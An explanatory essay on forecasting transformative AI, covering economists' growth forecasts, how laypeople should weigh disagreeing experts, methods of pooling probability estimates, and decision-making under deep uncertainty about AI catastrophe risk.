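| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid case a 14% chance on average. If it happened, the median economist expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of the fall. They expected the economy to be 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. That is close to Jones and Tonetti's 19%, but Jones and Tonetti's calculation covers only the automation of cognitive work, while the rapid case includes robots that can help in any home or factory. The economists must therefore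 expect very slow adoption or other problems. In their written reasons, they cited slow adoption most often, along with shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political unrest.

Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2030. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how fast AI would progress. So 98% of the disagreement between economists was about AI's effects.

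The speed of AI progress may still be important. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid case at most a 6.7% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. But since most thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, that gap changes their average forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. If they had expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same gap would have changed the forecast by nearly four points.

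The study has other weaknesses. "Rapid" covers many abilities at once, so some disagreement about effects may come from people imagining different AI systems. Karger and colleagues also suspect that the survey's prominent charts of past growth kept forecasts close to past rates. Still, the forecasts are the best available evidence of what economists expect, and few economists expect explosive growth even if AI improves very fast.

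### What has happened so far

AI now does a large part of the coding at leading AI companies, but estimates of how much this helps range from a few per cent (METR) to a doubling of engineers' speed (Kokotajlo). The weak-links calculation shows why the overall effect might be modest. If coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI does it instantly, the project goes only 1.7 times faster. Faster coding alone can't show that the self-improvement loop has started. Shorter times between equally large advances in AI would be better evidence, unless the speedup came from buying more chips.

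Some workers, mostly young ones, have felt effects. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in August 2026 that AI had not displaced workers widely, but that an employment gap for young workers in occupations exposed to AI had widened to 19%. AI may not have caused the gap. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline among young workers, but no strong link between the decline and whether their employers had adopted AI.

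Total output shows little sign of unusual growth. The American economy grew by an average of about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. Economists' estimates of what AI will add to annual productivity growth in the near future range from 0.07 to 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.65 points from the computer boom of the late 1990s. These figures are weak evidence about the effects of AI that could replace most workers, because companies do not have such AI yet.

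### Telling a delay from a refutation

People who expect explosive growth can explain any disappointing decade as a delay, so it matters what they would accept as evidence against their view. If AI still can't do most jobs reliably in 2040, they will have been wrong about AI's abilities, but their theory of growth will remain untested. If AI can do the jobs but few businesses use it, slow adoption is a plausible explanation for the lack of explosive growth, especially if new companies built around AI are growing fast and taking customers from older ones.

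Slow adoption could no longer explain the lack of faster growth once businesses were using AI for nearly everything it could do. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that AI assisted only 3.35% of American working hours in 2024. If AI did most of the work, the people it freed had found other jobs, and growth was still 2% or 3%, then weak links would be holding back growth as much as Jones and Tonetti think. The theory would fail more directly if AI and robots did practically all the work, including research, and growth still didn't accelerate.

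Growth figures alone may take too long to settle the question. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that eventually automates everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never does. Evidence from AI research could come sooner, because the loop in which AI improves AI could run in months. If AI chose and ran nearly all the experiments at a leading company, and progress did not speed up even with plenty of chips, that would be strong evidence against the theory of a software explosion.

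Even a real delay should somewhat lower your confidence in a theory that makes fast growth more likely. Suppose one theory gives a 50% chance that growth passes 5% within ten years of AI becoming able to do most office work, and another gives a 5% chance. If ten years pass and it hasn't happened, the odds of the first theory against the second are multiplied by 0.50/0.95. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now give the first about a 34% chance.

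## Whom should a non-expert believe when experts disagree?

Most people can't check whether AI will develop goals of its own, or whether a few tasks that are hard to automate will hold back economic growth. They have to rely on experts, who disagree. Philosophers have worked out in some detail how much one person's opinion should change another's, but their advice is most useful for disputes such as how much each person owes on a restaurant bill, and least useful for disputes like the one about AI.

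### What a missing consensus is evidence of

Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, so someone who knows no physics can sensibly accept it. Experts have reached no comparable agreement about powerful AI. In his 2021 essay on AI timelines, Karnofsky argues that this is only weak evidence against the idea that AI could transform the world this century. No academic field is responsible for the question, so the lack of a consensus doesn't mean that experts examined the idea and rejected it.

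Karnofsky has some sympathy for a sceptic who finds the idea too wild, doesn't feel able to judge it, and notices that the few people discussing it are very alike. This sceptic might want to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised each other's work and agreed. Karnofsky replies that AI might arrive first. If greenhouse gas emissions had begun only recently and climate science didn't exist yet, waiting decades for the science before cutting emissions would be a mistake. A person who always waits for a consensus will also never be among the first to act on a true warning. Karnofsky adds that critics tend to ignore ideas that nobody takes seriously, so a bad idea may need some attention before anyone finds the flaw.

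These are good reasons to look into the idea, but they apply just as well to false alarms. Karnofsky thinks people shouldn't dismiss it if they have investigated as far as is practical and found no flaw apart from the lack of consensus and a worry that they are deluding themselves. For a layperson, finding no flaw is weak evidence. Suppose you would spot the flaw in a bad argument one time in five. Finding none multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 1/0.8, which raises a 50% probability to only 56%. Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, could search much harder, and commissioned reviews from economists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers. He became more convinced, although some reviewers disagreed with the organisation's reports on significant points.

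Yudkowsky and Soares think the disagreement shows that AI is an immature science. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book, they point out that of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. Experts in a mature field don't disagree this much about how their own machines work. AI companies can train more and more capable systems without understanding them, so the field's immaturity is less reassuring than it would usually be. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter, by contrast, could not have built an atomic bomb.

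That is a good reason not to take comfort from the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the danger is real, since people in an immature field can overrate a danger as well as miss one. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves, and think the arguments' quality "mostly speaks for itself". But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied such arguments for weeks and weren't persuaded.

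A simpler explanation is that nobody knows when AI will transform the world. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that there isn't enough evidence to say. This uncertainty doesn't justify assuming that it won't happen soon, though people sometimes do. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also think it might not.

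### When equals disagree

The philosopher Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts with complete deference. If your local weather forecaster says there is a 60% chance of rain, you adopt that probability because you trust both her information and her judgement. If you have secretly been seeding the clouds, you should instead adopt the probability she would give if she knew that. But complete deference is rarely reasonable, because some forecasts, such as a rain of aubergines, would lead you to conclude that something was wrong with the forecaster.

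Deciding how to respond to a *peer* is harder. Elga calls someone your peer if you think, in advance, that they are as likely as you to be right if you disagree. On Elga's *equal-weight view*, you should still think so after you disagree, however convincing your own reasoning feels.

Suppose you and a friend watch 100 horse races and disagree about the winner every time. If you could reasonably be 70% confident in your own judgement each time, you would expect to have been right about 70 times, and could conclude that you were the better judge. But it would be absurd to conclude this without ever finding out who won a race.

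Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar view by imagining that you and a friend each work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in your heads. You get $43 and your friend gets $45. If the two of you have been equally accurate in the past, you should now think the two answers about equally likely. But if your friend gets $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can safely ignore that answer, because you have checked yours against common sense and your friend evidently hasn't.

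Christensen's rule is that you should explain a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. If you calculate $43 and your friend gets a different answer, you can't use your own answer as evidence that your friend made the mistake. But you can discount a friend's belief that her child is the best violinist in the school, because parents are generally poor judges of their own children.

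Kelly (2010) objects in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* that the equal-weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of something. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while another reads it carelessly and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, as though they had reasoned equally well. If both had read it carelessly and said 80%, their agreement would seem to make 80% reasonable. Kelly thinks people should count the original evidence as well as each other's opinions about it, so the person who read it correctly can stay closer to 20%.

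Christensen had already responded to an earlier and stronger version of Kelly's view, on which a person who has reasoned correctly needn't become any less confident when others disagree. If you got $43 but 17 people at your table who are expert at arithmetic all got $45, it would be irrational to remain just as sure of your answer, even if it later turned out to be right, because you would have strong evidence that you had made a mistake.

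Kelly is right that someone who has read the evidence correctly has an advantage, but people can use it only if they can tell they have it. A layperson usually can't tell which of two specialists has read the evidence correctly, so the choice between them depends in large part on how reliable each one looks to an outsider.

Philosophers haven't settled this dispute either. Christensen told 3:16 AM, an online philosophy magazine, that he was less confident in his view because some excellent colleagues reject it, though probably still more confident than the view allows. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) says that people should move toward the views of those who disagree with them on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. He thinks a rule that applied to itself could give incoherent advice.

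### Who counts as an equal

In another of Elga's examples, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have also discussed related questions, such as whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of them. Ann therefore doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable about abortion as she is, so the equal-weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own. If Ann set aside everything they disagree about, she would have nothing left with which to judge Beth's reliability on moral questions.

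The same thing happens with AI. A safety researcher who thinks that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources will trust a sceptic less for denying it, and a sceptic who distrusts long theoretical arguments will trust the researcher less for relying on them. Both can accept the equal-weight view and still barely change their minds, as happened in the adversarial collaboration.

Even close colleagues can continue to disagree widely about AI timelines. Erdil and Barnett both worked at Epoch AI when they debated the subject in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. Barnett thought his own timelines might be the shortest at Epoch and that Erdil expected the slowest progress of anyone there. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same forecasting model and publish together, but a reader of their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that their median dates weren't getting closer. A member of the team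 agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

Unlike Ann, non-experts who have no firm opinions on the surrounding questions can judge the experts by things outside the dispute, such as track records, incentives and time spent on the subject. But these criteria favour different groups, since the people with the best forecasting records are rarely those who have studied AI longest.

It helps to decide separately whom to trust on each part of the question. Elga notes that you can treat someone as your equal in arithmetic but not in ethics. Similarly, you could trust machine-learning researchers on why models fail, and economists on how quickly companies adopt new tools, without taking either group's word on human extinction.

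### How far to defer

The best argument for strong deference is that large groups can be much more reliable than their members. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of 11 people will then be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 99 people about 98% of the time. Elga accepts that the opinions of 99 peers who have assessed a question independently should far outweigh your own.

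But if all 99 people got their opinion from the same essay, the majority is no more likely to be right than the essay is. AI experts are somewhere in between. They have done some thinking of their own, but they also read each other's work, and people who find the same arguments convincing tend to end up in the same field.

You also have to use your own judgement to decide which experts to defer to. For the worst outcomes, the typical AI researcher's estimate was 5% and the typical safety leader's was 25%. Deference also depends on other people not deferring. If everyone adopted the average opinion, nobody would produce the independent opinions that make the average worth having.

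Surveys are still useful for correcting extreme views. A layperson who is sure that AI will destroy humanity, or sure that it can't, disagrees with the typical member of every group surveyed. To justify that much confidence, they would need to know something that all these groups have missed. Surveys are much less useful for deciding whether the chance is 5% or 25%.

### Two ways to average

Suppose you decide to give two people equal weight. The adversarial collaboration ended with median estimates for existential catastrophe of 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants. *Pooling* means combining such estimates into one by a stated rule. The obvious rule is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean:

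(0.12% + 20%) / 2 ≈ 10%

Another common rule is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 832 to 1 against, and 20% means odds of 4 to 1 against. You multiply these and take the square root:

√(832 × 4) ≈ 58

Odds of 58 to 1 against mean a probability of about 1.7%. So the two rules' answers differ by a factor of six, even though both rules treat the two people equally.

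The arithmetic mean makes sense if you think that one of the two people is right and have no idea which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 20%, and the sceptic's exact number hardly matters. The geometric mean makes sense if you think both people have part of the truth and that probabilities should be compared by ratios, so that a rise from 0.1% to 1% is about as big as one from 1% to 10%.

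| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 0.0001% and 20% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.12% and 40% | 20% | 2.8% |
| 0.12%, 0.12% and 20% | 6.7% | 0.7% |

One high estimate can keep the arithmetic mean high whatever the other person thinks, while one tiny estimate can make the geometric mean tiny, and an estimate of zero makes it zero. The geometric mean's sensitivity to tiny estimates is a serious problem because people are bad at estimating tiny probabilities. If you pooled a 20% estimate with that of the sceptic who moved from one in 100 million to one in 10 million after a video call, the sceptic's change would more than triple the geometric mean but leave the arithmetic mean at 10%.

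On the other hand, the arithmetic mean gives different results depending on whether you average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both people agree that some new finding is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptic goes from 0.12% to 1.2% and the concerned participant from 20% to 71%, for an average of 36%. If you average their original estimates and then update, you get 53%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 15% either way. Wilson, in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, raises a similar problem about order for Elga's view.

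The difference arises because the finding is also evidence about whom to believe. The concerned participant thought the finding more likely than the sceptic did, so someone who began by trusting them equally should now give the concerned participant 73% of the weight. With those weights, the arithmetic mean is 53% in either order.

Both rules also assume that the two people have mostly the same evidence. Suppose two doctors start at 50%, run separate tests on a patient, and each become 80% sure of a diagnosis. Both rules give an average of 80%. But each test multiplied the odds by 4, so together they justify odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. This problem matters less for the participants in the adversarial collaboration, because they had mostly read the same arguments.

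The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on who is in the pool. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration deliberately recruited equal numbers for each side, so equal weights reflect that choice, not the balance of expert opinion. Epoch AI instead weighted published forecasts by its team's rough view of their "relative trustworthiness", and warned that the forecasts did not all define the event in the same way.

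No method of pooling 0.12% and 20% is neutral. The more natural answer is 10% if you think one group, either the sceptics or the concerned participants, has basically misunderstood the situation, but something closer to 1.7% is reasonable if you think both are partly right. Anyone who reports a pooled figure should say which rule they used.

### Counting the same opinion twice

An *independent impression* is what you would believe from the arguments alone. An *all-things-considered view* also takes into account what other people believe. You should normally act on your all-things-considered view, since others may have noticed something you missed. But if people share only their all-things-considered views, others can easily count the same opinion more than once.

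Suppose Mei, Omar and Ruth study the arguments separately. Mei puts the chance of a catastrophe at 40%, and Omar and Ruth each put it at 10%, so the average of the three is 20%. Before publishing his estimate, Omar hears Mei's and moves halfway towards it, to 25%. Ruth reads both published estimates and averages them with her own 10%, which also gives 25%. A journalist who averages the three published numbers will get 30%. The average has risen although nobody has learned anything new about AI, because Mei's original estimate now has two thirds of the weight instead of one third.

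Kokotajlo partly deferred to others in this way when he made his forecast. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested to him that the gain from AI coding tools was doubling about every 3.6 months. He used five months instead, partly because he respects Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought progress was slower. This makes his date for an automated coder about six months later. Deferring may well make his forecast more accurate, but someone who averages it with Lifland's will count part of Lifland's opinion twice.

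People can also absorb opinions without noticing. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 in the first half of 2024. He thinks this was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Those people may have had good arguments, but an outsider who saw his forecast move toward theirs might have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

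Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that three extrapolations, based on coding speed, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, "independently" gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledged that they might still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

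### Should lasting disagreement make you less certain?

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines that give a real chance to a wide range of dates, rather than short or long ones. If many intelligent and well-informed people disagree with you, you can be confident in a narrow range only if you think they are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do. They also come from different fields, so no one person is in a good position to judge all their evidence.

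Ord also argues that the experts are themselves uncertain. Kokotajlo is famous for short timelines, and when Ord was writing, he considered 2028 the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his forecast ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

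The *AI 2027* forecasters say they have never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, although several newspapers implied that they were. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested thinking of the scenario as what would happen if progress were at about the "80th percentile fast". Brendan Halstead, who joined the later forecasts, lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, because its forecasts seemed overconfident.

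They have also changed their minds a great deal. Lifland's median date for AGI fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 by the end of 2024, and Kokotajlo's fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. By the end of 2025, both dates had moved about three years later. If someone's best guess can move by decades within a few years, a range of only two or three years around the latest guess is probably too narrow.

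Inside information might justify an expert's narrow forecast without justifying a layperson in adopting it. Dario Amodei, who sees models before outsiders do, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. He could argue that the people who disagree with him aren't his peers, and he may know something that justifies more confidence. But a layperson can't see that evidence, and other well-informed people, such as Erdil, expected much later dates.

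Unclear definitions also widen the range of predicted dates. Ord suggests AI will be transformative when it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. These could happen years apart, so two people who expect the same course of events might give different dates.

People with broad timelines should also revise them when new evidence arrives. Ord points out that people who disagree about the date have mostly moved their estimates earlier. Before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years, but many of them now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20.

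Ord suggests that a non-expert could reasonably mix the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made in 2023. For each year, you take the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, so any date that one of them thinks likely keeps a substantial chance. The combined forecast is visibly wide because the experts disagree. This works less well for a yes-or-no question such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Averaging 0.12% and 20% gives about 10%, the same result as if both experts had said 10%.

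## How should one reason and decide when a probability can hardly be given?

Someone who trusts the sceptics and the worried experts equally could average their estimates and put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. But 10% looks like a measurement, and this person may know only that the risk is between 0.1% and 20%. That range is too wide to settle some decisions, but it is enough when the same choice is best at every value in it.

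*Deep uncertainty* means that people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how the system works. People thinking about powerful AI face all three problems.

### What exactly is unknown

An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. You know every possible outcome of a draw, but not how frequent blue and yellow are. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains, no single set of probabilities fits both preferences. The first makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if blue is more likely than red. People seem to dislike bets whose odds they don't know. Here they could find out the odds by repeatedly drawing a marble, noting its color and putting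 it back.

Counting past cases can't give a probability for a theory that nobody can test. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) uses "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and keeps the word "uncertainty" for the rest. An insurer can measure the risk of fire by counting how many similar buildings burn down each year. Knight also describes a manufacturer who must decide whether to enlarge a factory and has too few similar cases to count. The manufacturer makes an estimate anyway and judges how far to trust it. Knight thought the difference between risk and uncertainty was one of degree, since no two buildings are exactly alike and no decision is wholly unique.

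The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper in twenty years' time as an example of something with "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Theories about how AI might escape human control are at least as hard to test as a forecast of that price.

People may also have missed some outcomes entirely, as early industrialists did with computers. Philosophers call this *unawareness*. You can add "something else" to a list of outcomes and give it 30%, but you can't say how good or bad it would be. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the usual method, multiplying each outcome's value by its probability, is therefore a poor fit. More data would not help much. You can do little beyond keeping some money and time in reserve.

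### Why "assign equal chances" fails

If you give every outcome the same chance because you have no idea which is likeliest, the probabilities depend on how you divide up the outcomes. Suppose you list two, that AI causes human extinction and that it doesn't. Each gets 50%. Now split the second into four: AI takes control but leaves people alive, a small group uses AI to rule everyone else, AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, or AI makes nearly everyone much better off. Extinction's probability drops to 20%, only because the list is longer.

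Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of a book someone is about to take from a shelf. You could say it has a one in two chance of being red, because it is either red or not, or a much lower chance, because red is one of many colours. Neither way of dividing up the possibilities is the natural one. You can't say how many colours there are either, since turquoise might count as a separate colour or as a shade of blue.

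The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose you know only that AI will make the economy double every one to ten years. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, the chance of a doubling time under two years is 11%. But you could also describe the range as 0.1 to 1 doublings a year. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the chance of more than half a doubling a year is 56%, even though this is the same event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a real case from climate science, where researchers can describe the same process by how long ice stays in a cloud or by how fast it falls.

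Giving outcomes equal probabilities is reasonable when they are symmetrical, like the two sides of a coin you know nothing about. Extinction and "AI turns out to be an ordinary technology" have no symmetry that would justify giving them the same probability.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of existential risk from AI. Forecasters can usually support an estimate with past cases or a tested theory. Car insurers have records of similar drivers. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have nothing comparable for extinction caused by AI, so they can only guess. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the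 AI experts' guesses ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

They also argue that a good track record can't show whom to trust about very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

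But that result depends heavily on the set-up. Suppose two forecasters answer the *same* 300 questions about rare events, and one always says 1% while the other always says one in a million. If none of the events happens, the odds shift by a factor of about 20 in favour of the second forecaster, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. So people can detect exaggerated estimates of rare events if they ask enough of the right questions. It is much harder to find 300 events similar enough to extinction by AI to test estimates of that risk.

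Their political argument is stronger. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a good reason, and a forecaster's hunch is a weak one. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, the people who lost out could fairly ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to individuals and companies using such forecasts for their own decisions, or to governments using forecasts of more measurable things, such as AI's effects on jobs.

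Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even for unique or rare events and can inform policy. Defenders of such estimates often argue that every choice implies a number anyway. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worth buying when the risk is above 2%. A government that refuses to buy it is betting that the risk is below 2%, even if it also refuses to give a probability. Avoiding numbers also makes claims hard to check. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock told a June 2026 panel that experts use "a distinct possibility" for anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

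This argument proves less than it seems to. Refusing the precaution implies at most that the government thinks the risk is below 2%, and doesn't commit it to a specific estimate such as 0.3% or 1.5%. If the government refused because it thought the precaution wouldn't work, the refusal may not imply even that much. You have to judge which side of the threshold the risk is on, but you don't need an exact probability.

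Uncertainty also counts against some of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They say restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader added that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. This is sensible, because measures suited to a 0.1% risk might be far too weak for a 20% one.

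Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. A 10% risk that nobody can reduce doesn't justify any spending on prevention, but a 1% risk might justify a lot if a cheap safeguard would halve it.

### Giving a range instead of a number

An *imprecise credence* is a range or set of probabilities in place of a single one. You can picture it as a committee whose members each have an exact probability. If their probabilities of a catastrophe run from 0.1% to 20%, they all agree that it is less likely than not, but disagree about whether the risk is above 2%.

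Ranges can show how much evidence there is, which Keynes called its *weight*. Suppose you have tossed one coin a hundred times and seen about fifty heads. A second coin may be biased, and you have never tossed it. You might give heads 50% for both, although you know far more about the first. With ranges, you could give 50% for the first and, say, 10% to 90% for the second. People who prefer single numbers reply that the difference will show up later, since a run of heads would change your estimate much more for the second coin.

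A range of probabilities can also show the difference between being undecided and thinking two options are equally good. If you thought two jobs were equally good, an extra $10 a year would be enough reason to choose one. It wouldn't be enough if you were undecided because you couldn't tell how either job would turn out.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would always have an exact probability, never a range such as 10% to 80%. He argues this even for cases where a range seems much better. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems silly.

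Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. Someone tells you that they will offer you two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A wins you $15 if it stays dry and loses you $10 if it rains.
- Bet B wins you $15 if it rains and loses you $10 if it stays dry.

Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. Your range includes values on both sides of each threshold, so refusing either bet seems reasonable. But if you refuse both, you give up a guaranteed $5, because whatever the weather, one bet would have won $15 and the other would have lost $10.

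You could avoid this mistake by always using the midpoint of your range, 45%. Elga replies that if it was unreasonable to have an exact credence of 45%, it is no more reasonable to bet exactly as if you had one. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of decisions. One defence is to decide on both bets together, because taking both beats refusing both at every probability. This works if you know that both bets are coming, as you do in Elga's example.

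If your range is very wide, you may also never learn anything. If you start with every probability from 0% to 100%, new evidence changes the probabilities in between, but the range remains 0% to 100%. With a range of 0.1% to 20%, strong evidence would move both ends. So ranges are useful only if you are willing to rule some probabilities out. The ends of the range are judgements too, and someone else might reasonably have chosen 0.05% and 30%.

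### A decision that a range settles, and one it doesn't

Suppose your credence in some catastrophe runs from 0.1% to 20%, and a precaution that costs 1 would certainly prevent a loss of 50. (The unit could be a billion dollars.) On average, the precaution saves 50 times the probability *p*, so it pays for itself if:

p × 50 > 1, which means p > 2%

Consider a precaution that costs 1 and saves 50 if the event it guards against happens. If the probability of the event is 0.1%, the precaution saves 0.05 on average, so you lose 0.95 by buying it. If the probability is 20%, it saves 10 on average, so you gain 9. Knowing only that the probability is between 0.1% and 20% therefore doesn't settle whether to buy it.

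A precaution that costs 0.02 is worth buying if the risk is above 0.04%. Even at 0.1%, the low end of the range, the expected loss it prevents is more than twice its cost, so it is worth buying wherever in the range the true risk lies. If it worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 0.08%, and it would still be worth buying. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and a safety researcher who puts it at 20% can therefore agree to buy it while still disagreeing about the risk.

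To decide on the expensive precaution, you need a further rule. Choosing by *expected value* requires a single probability. The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 20% is about 10%, which makes the precaution well worth its price, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.6%, which makes it slightly too expensive.

You could instead compare each option's *worst case* within the range. Or you could choose the option with the *least regret*, where regret is how much worse you do than you would have with the better option. The table shows the average result of each choice.

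| | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 20% | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the precaution | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.95 |
| Don't buy it | −0.05 | −10 | −10 | 9 |

You should buy it under either rule. If it cost 6, though, the rules would lead to different choices. Buying it would still give you the better worst case (−6 against −10), but your largest regret would be 5.95 if you bought it and only 4 if you didn't.

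None of these rules is neutral. The worst-case rule depends entirely on the top of the range, so adding one very pessimistic expert can change the decision. A stricter version ignores probability altogether, and would require accepting a certain loss of 49 to prevent a loss of 50 that was almost certain not to happen. For a yes-or-no choice like this one, least regret gives the same answer as using the midpoint, about 10%, which should trouble anyone who found 10% falsely precise.

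Greaves discusses what a person may do when the range of probabilities doesn't settle a choice. Under a permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless some other option is better at every probability in the range. You may then buy the expensive precaution or not, but you must buy the cheap one. Under a strict rule, an option is acceptable only if no other option is better at any probability in the range. Neither buying the expensive precaution nor refusing it is then acceptable, yet you have to do one or the other. The permissive rule is more sensible in practice, although you still have to make the hard choices yourself.

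### When you can't tell whether an action helps

These calculations assumed that the precaution could only reduce the risk. But people often can't tell whether an action would make things better or worse in the long run, a problem philosophers call *cluelessness*.

Greaves begins with a case where unforeseeable effects are less of a problem than they seem. Helping an old woman across the road slightly changes when you and she meet other people, which eventually changes which children are born. One of those children might become a murderous dictator. But not helping her could lead to a dictator in the same way, and you have no reason to think either is more likely. The two possibilities cancel out when you compare the expected results of helping and not helping, so you should help her.

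Charities that give out bed nets to prevent malaria are a harder case. The nets save children's lives, which also affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and others that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so you can't assume they cancel out, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

Restrictions on AI development are like the bed nets in this way. Supporters say a delay would give researchers time to make AI safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase the danger. Suppose a restriction brings a sure loss of 0.02 and might lower the risk of losing 50 by five percentage points or raise it by one. Its expected result is then between a gain of 2.48 and a loss of 0.52. Removing the sure loss would hardly change this range, so a small sure loss is no longer enough to justify the restriction.

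Greaves notes that people often face the same problem when they choose a degree or a job, or decide whether to have children. Most of them manage without much anguish. Greaves leaves open whether people who worry about the long-run effects of charity are overreacting, or whether philosophers have not yet found what makes decisions about charity feel worse.

DiGiovanni goes further, arguing that people who want to count every effect on everyone, however distant, should suspend judgement about which strategies are better overall, because they can't conceive of many of those effects. His argument has less force for narrower aims. You can know that a safeguard makes an AI model harder to steal without knowing how the safeguard will affect the next million years.

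### Waiting for better information

If you can't decide now, you may be able to decide better later. Suppose a study next year will tell you whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, and for now you think each is equally likely. If you buy the expensive precaution today, you pay 1. If you wait, you will pay 1 if the study finds a high risk, and otherwise you will face an average loss of only 0.05:

50% × 1 + 50% × 0.05 = 0.525

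So waiting saves you nearly half the cost, provided you can still buy the precaution next year. If it is too late by then, you face an average loss of about 5 instead. On these numbers, waiting is a mistake if the chance of being too late is more than about 11%. That threshold drops to about 5% if things move too fast only when the risk is high.

This is a serious problem with AI, which is changing so quickly that a three-year study may describe systems nobody uses any more. We may also have no clear answer to some questions, such as whether a superintelligence would obey people, until somebody builds one.

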